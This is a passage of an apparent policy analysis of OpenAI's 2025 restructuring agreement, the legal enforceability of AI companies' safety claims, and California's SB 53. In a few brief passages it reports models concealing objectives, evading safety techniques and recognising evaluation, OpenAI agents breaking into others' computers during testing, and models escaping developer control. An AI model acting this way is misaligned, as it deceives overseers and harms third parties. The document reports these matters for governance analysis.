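The letter was much vaguer about safety. OpenAI said that it would develop its models "with safety as a top priority", that it had a "robust safety track record", and that its commitment to safety "grows stronger" as AI accelerates. The letter did not mention the Safety and Security Committee, the group of directors that already oversaw the company's safety practices and later became central to the agreement. OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would choose the new company's directors, but it also confirmed that those directors would have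 to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, which left them free to weigh profit against safety.

Opponents argued that OpenAI's conduct already contradicted its assurances. The Not For Private Gain campaign quoted Altman's 2017 statement that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In May 2023 he told Congress that nonprofit control, profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The campaign asked why OpenAI was treating these safeguards as obstacles by the following year. Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that the whole enterprise had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, when the board dismissed and then reinstated Altman.

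OpenAI replied that its mission required the money. GPT-3, its 2020 language model, had needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. OpenAI argued that donations could not pay for that, and that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable purpose would build AGI instead. This is a good reason to take investors' money, and perhaps to remove the caps on their profits. It is a weaker reason to take control away from the nonprofit, which OpenAI no longer planned to do by the time it wrote the letter.

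The petitioners also said that OpenAI's employees had backed Altman in November 2023 because they stood to make money. OpenAI called the claim "outrageous" and said there was "no reason to question the integrity" of their support. Bonta could not have determined the employees' motives from either side's papers, but he did not need to, because his office could put a promise that the nonprofit would appoint the directors in an agreement whatever those motives were.

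The petitioners wanted him to go further and transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to independent organisations. They cited nonprofit health companies that became for-profit businesses in the 1990s, such as Blue Cross of California. OpenAI answered that those cases rested on statutes about health facilities, and that its nonprofit was not converting to anything. In a further letter that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) said the revised plan might be a step in the right direction, but asked for more detail.

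### The warning of 5 September 2025

Four months later, the attorneys general raised a different objection. In a letter to OpenAI's board dated 5 September, they cited Adam Raine's suicide in California and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, both after long exchanges with ChatGPT. They wrote that whatever safeguards OpenAI had in place had not worked. They asked the company for information about its safety precautions and governance, and said they expected it to correct problems where appropriate.

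Before the September letter, most of the public argument had been about who would control the company and own its profits. The letter connected the restructuring to the product's effects on people. Because Bonta and Jennings held that OpenAI's charitable mission already required it to deploy AI safely, they could consider a failure of its safeguards in the same review. Neither Taylor's reassuring reply nor Bonta's good impression of Altman ended the negotiations. The memorandum followed on 27 October, about seven weeks after the letter.

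### What OpenAI agreed to

The memorandum has 28 numbered paragraphs. Most of the first 21 are "representations", meaning statements by OpenAI on which Bonta relied when he agreed not to object. Jennings issued her statement of no objection a day later, with nearly the same conditions. These are the ones that bear most directly on safety:

| Condition | What OpenAI had said in May | Who can check it | After a breach |
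|---|---|---|---|
| The company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Safety was "a top priority" | Anyone can read the rule, but only insiders see the directors' reasons | The state can sue, and large shareholders may be able to |
| The nonprofit appoints the directors and can remove them | It would have this power | Anyone, from the company's certificate of incorporation | The state can sue, and the nonprofit can assert its rights as a shareholder |
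| The Safety and Security Committee can stop a release | OpenAI had a "robust safety track record" | California receives the contract that gives the committee its approval right | The nonprofit can enforce the contract, and the state can sue |
| The nonprofit warns the attorneys general of major changes | OpenAI hoped to "continue working closely" with Bonta's office | The two offices | The state can sue, and in California an incomplete notice does not count |
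| Two of the nonprofit's directors stay off the company's board | The nonprofit's board was "majority independent" | Anyone, from the lists of directors | The state can sue |

Paragraph 8 of the memorandum requires the company's certificate to forbid directors to consider shareholders' financial interests, or anything else except the mission, on safety and security issues. Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion but might help an attacker shut down a power grid. The directors could not weigh the $1 billion against the risk, as they could if they only had to balance the mission against other interests.

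OpenAI has not explained publicly how it decides which issues those are. Directors can also consider money as a means of serving the mission. The May letter argued that if OpenAI could not compete with richer rivals, it could not ensure that AGI was beneficial. A director who believes this could obey the rule and still approve a risky release, because falling behind would harm the mission. To show a breach, an official would need minutes or messages in which directors gave revenue itself as a reason. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) urged the attorneys general to require a written record of the committee's reasoning at the time of each important decision, but the memorandum does not require one.

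The nonprofit controls the company through special shares called Class N. While it holds them, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell major assets or create new shares that vote on directors. Investors can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company's shares. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes against a dismissal, investors would need about 90% of the remaining votes, so the nonprofit can protect a cautious director fairly well.

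The nonprofit's board can also give up the Class N shares and the approval rights that come with them. The attorneys general would presumably learn of this beforehand, because the nonprofit must give them 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

### The committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

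This condition is much stronger than a promise to follow a safety framework. A company that writes its own thresholds can set them leniently, or meet them while ignoring a danger they do not cover, and the committee can object in either case.

The memorandum is less clear about models still in training, which matters because the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in testing. The committee oversees the development of these models, but the strongest measure the memorandum names is stopping a release. The company could read that as the limit of the committee's power, while the committee could answer that its approval right covers any action related to safety. A board resolution of 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's authority and may settle the question, but OpenAI had not published it by September 2026.

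If the company released a model over the committee's objection, it would plainly break the agreement. Bonta or Jennings would find it harder to act if the committee never objected, because the memorandum doesn't require it to use its power in any particular case. They would have to argue under charity law that its members had neglected their duties to the mission. Not For Private Gain says they could, in principle, if the committee failed to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

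### Notice, overlapping boards and the courts

In May OpenAI had told Bonta that it looked forward to "continuing to engage" with his office. The memorandum instead requires senior members of the company to be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in its own rights. California also gets notice before either headquarters leaves the state. Bonta can hire experts to study a proposed change at the nonprofit's expense, and the 21 days do not begin if the notice leaves out required information. No clause requires his consent, so he would use the 21 days to decide whether to go to court.

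The memorandum does less to separate the two boards, which have almost the same members. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company, but he can observe its board meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one other director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Everyone else could continue on both.

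Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides whether a business relationship compromises a director's independence.

The memorandum sets no fines. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where a judge could presumably order the nonprofit to comply. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Bonta promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had told him every fact that mattered to his review, so a serious omission could give him grounds to reopen the matter.

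Under paragraph 25 of the memorandum, no oral or written understanding outside the text binds either side. Anything Altman told Bonta in a meeting therefore has no force under the agreement unless it appears in the text. Bonta seems to have accepted this knowingly, since his office had just spent months deciding what the memorandum should include.

Some of the memorandum's conditions are still close to plain assurances. Under paragraph 12, OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". Almost any measure would satisfy this, even one that worked badly. The condition is one of the weakest, although the September letter was mainly about these risks. Bonta may have expected to use other laws to protect children, and the memorandum leaves him free to do so.

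The company must also publish OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode about the agreement, describes this commitment as binding. Not For Private Gain says it would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate, which it is not. The memorandum supports Not For Private Gain's reading, because it requires the company to publish the Charter and describes its contents as principles the company will use.

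Officials outside California and Delaware have no rights under either document. When a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 (Lyn, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, 2026), it had to rely on its members' existing investigative powers.

### Whether it was a good bargain

Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had fought the restructuring and helped write Not For Private Gain's statements. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that the result was certainly better than the December plan, but that it was harder to call it a great deal compared with the structure OpenAI already had, and that it was "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

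Whitmer thought the Safety and Security Committee had real power on paper and that its members could reasonably be seen as quite a good team. But he worried that four part-time directors, without staff of their own, would have to stand up to investors over models worth billions of dollars. He considered the loss of the nonprofit's claim on AGI the worst part. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, which previously would have ended once OpenAI achieved AGI, now run until 2032 and cover AGI as well.

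Politicians who supported the deal said less about such trade-offs. Chris Coons, a senator from Delaware, was "thrilled" with it and said it kept a nonprofit in control while leaving the company flexible enough to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). The nonprofit does control appointments and safety decisions, but the directors can weigh the mission against profit on everything else, including lobbying and pricing.

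Many critics thought the overlap between the boards undermined the rest of the agreement. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). If the same people run the charity and the company, using the charity's power to dismiss the company's directors would mostly mean dismissing themselves. They might conscientiously keep the two roles separate, but nobody outside the boardroom could tell whether they did.

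The nonprofit's financial interest adds to the problem. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The stake valued the whole company at about $500 billion, so the target is roughly $5 trillion, leaving aside any new shares. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee towards releasing models quickly. The directors would not receive the extra shares themselves, but they would know when deciding whether to delay a product that a delay might cost their charity a great deal of money.

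The nonprofit did lose legal power in 2025, as the critics say, but Altman's return in November 2023 had already shown that it could not always use the power it had. The committee could have the same difficulty, although a request to delay one model is easier to sustain than the removal of a popular chief executive, and the committee can make it without convincing the whole company to replace its leader.

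### The first year under the agreement

The best evidence that the conditions affected OpenAI's conduct is Kolter's sworn testimony in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and Kolter said that nobody had resisted. His testimony deserves more weight than a statement of commitment because he was describing specific acts under oath. Not For Private Gain, which published the passage in its September 2026 update, called it encouraging. The passage does not show which models the committee held up, for how long or why.

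The update rated OpenAI on 20 conditions. It found the company compliant on five and presumed compliance on another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It judged three potentially breached, one partly met and one uncertain, and two were not yet due. Even committed watchdogs could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the conditions from public information. Bonta and Jennings can learn more in their meetings with OpenAI, but nothing about those meetings is public.

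One of the three possible breaches concerned resources. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help the Safety and Security Committee, though it had hired people to make grants. The nonprofit also still had no chief executive. The company must provide the staff and services the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what those are. If the committee lacks help, the board may not have asked for it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to play down the nonprofit's oversight, but it is an odd description of a body that can stop a release.

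OpenAI may also have breached the condition on directors' independence in July 2026, when it appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI features as a customer on its website. Under the memorandum, OpenAI's for-profit board decides whether that relationship could compromise their judgment.

The appointment of Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026 met one of the conditions that were not yet due. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and then worked on evaluating AI models for the federal government. Whitmer had wondered the year before whether the extra director would be a real safety expert or a "shill", and Christiano is clearly an expert. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee's four earlier members stayed on, two of its five members now answer only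 to the nonprofit.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that the official was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. Joining both would have left the condition unmet. But the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, announced that he would be only a nonvoting observer on the company's board. He has kept his government post and will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

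In February 2026 a scholar of nonprofit accountability noted, in an article carried by Mint, that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on its latest tax form. The earlier version referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The change attracted more attention than it deserved as evidence about the agreement. The form became public only in November 2025, just after the restructuring, but it covered 2024.

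The new wording did not breach the memorandum, which protects the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The wording appeared in a tax form, which cannot amend the certificate, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission after the restructuring. But the certificate itself gives safety limited protection. In the 2020 version that 80,000 Hours quotes, the central purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and "safely" appears only in a later sentence about work that the nonprofit "may" support. An attorney general who wanted to enforce safety through the mission would have to argue that an unsafe AGI could not benefit everyone. The argument is sensible, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute what it requires in a particular case.

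### The OpenAI Report Card

About a year after the agreement, a campaigning website called the *OpenAI Report Card* graded the company's compliance with the memorandum and the law. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control and governance "but not the intent". It pointed out that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Christiano, are not on the company's board, and it called Christiano's appointment a last-minute step that looked like public relations.

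The card is advocacy, and some of its details are slanted to support its conclusion. It says the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline and just over a month after the Hugging Face attack made headlines, but both gaps were seven weeks. It also claims that the agreement and the law require OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. They require this of the nonprofit's directors, but they require it of the company's directors only on safety and security.

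The card may give the appointment too much credit. It says that the memorandum required the Foundation to add a director who serves only there. But the clause says that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", besides the committee's chair, will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means October 2025, somebody already on the nonprofit's board had to leave the company's board, and hiring Christiano would not satisfy the clause. If it means whoever is a director when the year ends, he satisfies it. The second meaning is probably intended, because Delaware asks only that two of the nonprofit's directors not serve on the company's board, regardless of when they joined.

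OpenAI gives a different account of why it chose him. When it announced the appointment, the Foundation said that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and it credited the two attorneys general with helping to strengthen the arrangements. Both accounts may be true, since a company under public pressure and facing a deadline can still choose a good director.

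The card's main criticism of the overlapping boards is sound, but it applies largely to what the attorneys general accepted. They asked for two separate directors and got them. To get a nonprofit board that could outvote the people who also run the company, they would have had to ask for a majority of separate directors, probably while OpenAI still needed their agreement.

It is harder to tell whether directors followed the rule to consider only the mission on safety. Not For Private Gain rated the rule potentially breached, largely because of the Hugging Face attack. But directors who thought only of the mission could still have misjudged the danger, so the attack does not prove that they considered profits. In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the attack under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. Those laws let his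 office argue from what OpenAI did and what it told the public, without having to prove what its directors were thinking.

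## When a statement about safety can be enforced

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies partly on what OpenAI had told the public about its tests. OpenAI had no contract with the public to run those tests "with constant oversight", and no California resident could have sued to make it do so. But a state can financially penalise a business for false or misleading statements about what it does, including assurances that nobody could have forced it to keep.

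Google listed its shares in 2004 with the motto "Don't be evil", which the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) calls righteous-sounding but vague. A regulator could hardly have enforced it. But Google had also told Gmail users that it would ask for their consent before using their information for a new purpose. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, charged that Google had broken this promise when it launched a social network called Buzz. Google settled without admitting wrongdoing, under an order that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices. A year later the FTC charged it with misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Google paid $22.5 million, then a record, because a binding order now covered its voluntary promises about privacy.

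### The test for deception

The FTC (1983) set out its current test for deception in a letter to the chairman of a congressional committee. As the FTC (2016) restated it, a business acts deceptively if something it says, does or leaves out would probably mislead reasonable consumers in that situation and is material to them. A claim is material if it would probably affect what they do or decide about the product.

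The first element covers both spoken and written claims, and the FTC gave "failure to perform promised services" as an example. F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine for car dealers, explains that the agency does not have to find a customer who believed the claim. ANA (2025), an advertisers' association, notes that the agency does not have to prove actual injury either.

The reasonable consumer is an ordinary member of the audience a company is addressing. If a company markets a chatbot to teenagers, the FTC asks what a reasonable teenager would take its claims to mean. A claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

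A state that wants to sue over the most severe risks of AI may have trouble proving that a company's safety claims were material. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child will care whether the company has tested how it responds to talk of suicide. Somebody who wants help with a spreadsheet may not care whether the company supervises its training runs, since the danger falls mostly on other people. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, which should help the state, but a company can try to rebut the presumption.

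Under the FTC's test, an executive who believes what he says can still deceive people if the company does not do what he thinks it does. This makes the test useful to an official who cannot judge his motives.

Every state has its own law against unfair or deceptive practices. Florida courts must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, and New Mexico courts must be guided by them where possible. California courts ask whether a statement is likely to deceive members of the public. New Mexico's law covers only false or misleading statements that a business makes knowingly, so an official there has to show what the company knew. The FTC opened its own inquiry into AI companies in 2026, but it usually cannot fine a business for a first deception. State attorneys general usually can, and they can ask for a separate penalty for each violation.

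Consumer protection laws may not cover what an executive tells an attorney general in a private meeting. If he misleads only her, she has to rely on another law, such as the ban on certain false statements in California's 2025 act for frontier developers, or on an agreement in which the company warranted that the facts it gave were true. Her consumer protection case is much stronger if the company has said the same thing on its website or to a newspaper, as companies often do.

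### Why courts dismiss vague claims

Courts call a claim puffery if it is too vague or promotional for anyone to treat it as a statement of fact. The FTC likewise said in 1983 that it would not usually pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously.

The leading case on general statements about compliance concerns the health insurer Cigna. In January 2016 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, barred Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious violations. Cigna's share price fell after it disclosed the agency's letter, and investors sued. According to Midpage, the investors relied on Cigna's statements that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules, that it allocated significant resources to compliance and, in its code of ethics, that its employees should act with integrity.

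A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of *Singh v. Cigna Corp*. Cabranes (2019) wrote that the investors had taken "banal and vague corporate statements" about the importance of compliance, added some violations, and called the result fraud. He concluded that such statements "do not invite reasonable reliance" and so could not be materially misleading. He called the code of ethics a "textbook example" of puffery, in a passage that Simpson Thacher (2019) quotes. The law firm Proskauer points out that the court did not need to decide whether Cigna had meant to deceive anyone.

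The same court had ruled the other way in 2014, in a case against the Chinese solar panel maker JinkoSolar. JinkoSolar had told investors about its pollution control equipment and 24-hour environmental teams while one of its factories was allegedly failing to stop pollution. The court let the case go ahead because a reasonable investor could take comfort from such a detailed description. Dorsey & Whitney (2019), another law firm, adds that Cigna had made its claims alongside remarks about how many complicated rules it faced, which the judges thought suggested caution rather than confidence.

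The Cigna ruling does not protect every statement in a code of conduct. Pomerantz's *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud* describes a later case against Signet Jewelers, in which a federal judge refused to dismiss claims over what the company's codes promised about harassment. Pomerantz represents investors, so it has an interest in playing down the Cigna ruling, but the judge did hold that the ruling had not changed the law on materiality. Judges applying a state's consumer law also need not follow Cigna, and they may expect less scepticism from a parent than from an investor.

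### Five sentences about safety

These rulings suggest how a court might treat five things an AI executive could tell the public:

| Statement | Evidence that could disprove it | Could it support a case? |
|---|---|---|
| "We are committed to safety." | Almost none, because it describes a motive | Very unlikely |
| "We invest heavily in testing." | Budgets, if the company spends next to nothing | Unlikely |
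| "We believe this model is safe for teenagers." | Messages or test results that contradict the belief | Possibly |
| "Our staff monitor every test around the clock." | Staff rotas and monitoring logs | Likely |
| "We release no model before outside testing." | The dates of each release and each test | Very likely |

"We are committed to safety" closely resembles Cigna's code of ethics, and "we invest heavily in testing" resembles Cigna's claim about significant resources. A number would make the claim about investment much easier to enforce. In *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) report such a number from Anthropic, which said that safety work took up about 6% of its computing power for AI research in a week it sampled in July. Anybody with the company's records could check that figure.

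The statement about teenagers is an opinion, but it can still mislead. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 securities case, the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for stating an opinion it does not hold, or for leaving out facts about the opinion's basis that investors would expect to hear. An attorney general could make a similar argument under consumer law if the executive's safety team had advised against releasing the model to teenagers, or if nobody had tested it with them in mind.

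The claim about monitoring describes a present fact and is nearly the same as JinkoSolar's claim about teams on duty 24 hours a day. OpenAI's alleged statement about "constant oversight" also describes a present fact, though its lawyers could argue about what counts as oversight.

A company that says "We release no model before outside testing" is both describing its practice and making a promise. The description is false if the company has already released a model without outside testing. The promise is harder to enforce, because a company that made it sincerely and later changed its mind did not lie when it made it. The attorney general would have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that it kept advertising the promise after abandoning it. She could also lose a dispute over what "outside testing" means if a consultant had spent two days with the model.

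The sentence could be true of a company whose agents break into someone else's computers while it is still testing them, as OpenAI's did.

### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, won two lawsuits against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, at trial in 2026. In the first, which concerned child safety, a jury found in March that Meta had made false or misleading statements, and agreed that it had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and the platforms' effects on children's mental health, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). The trial lasted nearly seven weeks, and the penalty was $375 million. The verdict rested on more than Meta's statements, because the jury also found "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's inexperience.

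In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to repair the harm to young people. By late September Meta had asked him to amend his orders, as KANW's *New Mexico jury overwhelmingly sides with state* (2026) reports.

The second case is more useful for judging executives' statements, because the jury had to consider them one by one. It arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a personality quiz harvested data from about 87 million Facebook profiles for a political consulting firm. One of the statements at issue came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who said in 2010, "We do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone" (Hendricks, 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*).

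On 25 September the jury sided with the state on 26 of 29 statements, according to one of the state's lawyers. It found that Facebook had misled people about their control over their data, its efforts against hate speech and misinformation, and whether it applied its rules equally to everyone. The state failed to prove its case on three subjects, including Facebook's claims about removing graphic violence and false COVID cures.

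The jury also found that Facebook had misrepresented its commitment to investigate thoroughly after the scandal. The promise was about future conduct and "thoroughly" is imprecise, but Facebook made the promise in response to a particular scandal, and people worried about their data had reason to rely on it. An AI company that promises a full investigation after an accident could face the same argument.

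The jury counted 43,899,720 violations, or about 20 for each resident of New Mexico. The law allows up to $5,000 per violation, or $219 billion in total. According to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, the state asked for $35–40 billion and Meta argued for no more than $3.4 billion. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, about $570 per violation. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the amount owed grows by 15% a year until Meta pays.

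Meta had said it would appeal. Its lawyer argued that the jury had not found "that any New Mexican heard or saw these statements, or was harmed by them". New Mexico's law covers statements that merely tend to mislead, so the lawyer's argument is probably stronger against the size of the penalty than against the verdict. Meta also said that even an award ten times its own figure would violate the Constitution. An appeals court might well reduce the number of violations, the penalty or both.

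If the method of counting survives, one deceptive statement to 2 million people would cost a company about $1.1 billion, at $570 per person. In the earlier example, keeping the promise costs $50 million and breaking it carries a 20% chance of detection. A penalty of that size would have an expected cost of about $230 million, so keeping the promise would be worthwhile even for a company that cares nothing for its reputation.

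Other states might not get the same result. Forty-eight states settled with Meta in August for $18 billion in total, less than New Mexico won alone, but they avoided the risk of losing at trial or on appeal. Before the judge set New Mexico's penalty, Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told KRWG that the case was unlikely to penalise Meta "in a meaningful way" (*New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, 2026). Meta's shares were up 2% after the judge announced the $25 billion penalty.

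### What Anthropic told its investors

Although an executive who reassures an attorney general usually gains by leaving out bad news, a company that sells shares to the public has reason to disclose it. Under federal securities law, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration document, which includes the prospectus, contains a false statement of material fact or omits one that it should have included. They can do so without proving that the company meant to deceive them. State officials can use similar state laws, and New York's attorney general can sue for securities fraud without proving intent.

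Anthropic sold its shares under these rules, pricing 980 million of them at $83 each on 18 November, the day its registration took effect (Anthropic, 2026). Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that business risks filled 93 of the 335 pages Anthropic had filed in October, compared with 38 pages in the prospectus of its rival SpaceX.

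Some of Anthropic's disclosures would be very useful to an official who had heard only that it tests its models carefully. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". In a draft that Wang and Soni reviewed, Anthropic said that models may know when it is evaluating them, which puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also said it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

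None of this contradicts a sincere commitment to safety. But an attorney general could take each warning to her next meeting and ask what the company is doing about it.

She should not treat the length of the list as proof of candour. Adding a warning takes little effort and may protect a company from a lawsuit, so careful and careless companies both have reason to warn about everything. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, finance professor Jay Ritter says that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's filing was not candid enough. He argues that Anthropic played down both the danger and how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

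The warnings also concern harm to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that a prospectus covers harm to everyone else only when it might become a cost to the company. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement". A state could ask for a similar statement, but it would need its own penalty for omissions because companies would not face the threat of investors' lawsuits.

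A warning can mislead investors if the company describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Facebook told investors in 2017 that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share sales, charged Facebook with misleading investors, and the company paid $100 million to settle. Anthropic took the safer approach at least once in its prospectus. When it warned about misuse of its models, it described how it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool in September 2025 to try to break into about 30 targets.

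Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", in a passage Chakravorti quotes. For example, if a company advertised that its tests proved a model safe while telling investors in its prospectus that models may behave differently under test, an attorney general could use the prospectus to show that the company knew its tests were not proof of safety. That evidence could decide the case in states such as New Mexico, where the law requires proof that the company knew its statement was false.

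### Whether liability makes companies vague

If courts punish precise claims and excuse vague ones, companies have a reason to be vague. Dorsey & Whitney says that the Cigna ruling "effectively offered companies guidance" on how to describe their compliance policies. A lawyer advising an AI company after the Meta verdicts might well replace "our staff monitor every test" with "we take monitoring seriously". The public would learn less, and officials would have less to check.

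Companies also retreat from precise promises when nobody is suing them. In its 2023 safety framework, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the third level in place. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not published the full definition, which was to include tests for signs that a model was approaching the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that its current policy, revised in October 2024, did set out thresholds for the fourth level. A journalist could catch the change because the original promise was specific. A company that had promised only to "keep improving its safeguards" would have avoided the criticism.

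The objection is partly right, but some of the vagueness it predicts would do no harm. If a company isn't going to monitor every test, a vague statement is better for the public than a false promise that it will. Companies also lose something by being vague. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system wants to know exactly how the developer tested it, and a company with good practices has trouble standing out if it describes them in the same words as everyone else.

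Officials can ask for more than a company chooses to say. An attorney general who hears "we take testing seriously" can ask who tested the latest model, when, and whether anybody recommended a delay. The 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI after their meeting similarly asked exactly how it would stop new images.

A company's refusal to answer can also be informative. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that if a seller can prove what it knows, a sceptical buyer should assume the worst about anything the seller withholds. Companies with the best safety records will answer, so those with merely good records must also answer to avoid being mistaken for bad ones. The argument is weaker when companies have honest reasons to keep quiet, and AI developers have some, such as protecting trade secrets from rivals and security details from thieves. An official can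 partly address these concerns by offering to keep the answers confidential.

A state regulator needs enough expertise to ask the right questions, since a well-advised company will answer only what she asks. She can subpoena records of what the company has done, but a subpoena cannot make it promise what it will do next year. For that she needs either something the company wants from her, as Bonta had in 2025, or a statute that requires developers to make specific commitments and keep them.

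## What state AI laws require instead of trust

California passed an AI transparency law in September 2025. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States when it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy much of its wording. California's attorney general can already sue a large developer for breaking its own published safety rules, even if its executives sincerely believe in them. New York's attorney general will be able to do so from January 2027, and Illinois's from January 2028.

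### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither test depends on how a company behaves. A large developer has to publish a safety framework even if it is scrupulous, and recklessness does not extend that duty to a smaller one.

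The act concerns catastrophic risk, narrowly defined as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

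Bonta's 2025 talks with Altman, which led to the phrase "authentically committed", were about a chatbot's effects on children, so SB 53 would not have helped him with that problem. He would still have needed consumer protection law or his authority over charities.

### What a large developer has to do

California requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. Until 2026, a company that ignored its published framework was breaking a voluntary commitment, but doing so now violates California law.

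When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request, but officials could learn from them about risks from a model that no customer has yet seen.

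Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The California Legislature recognised four kinds of incident:

1. somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and the result is death or injury;
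2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
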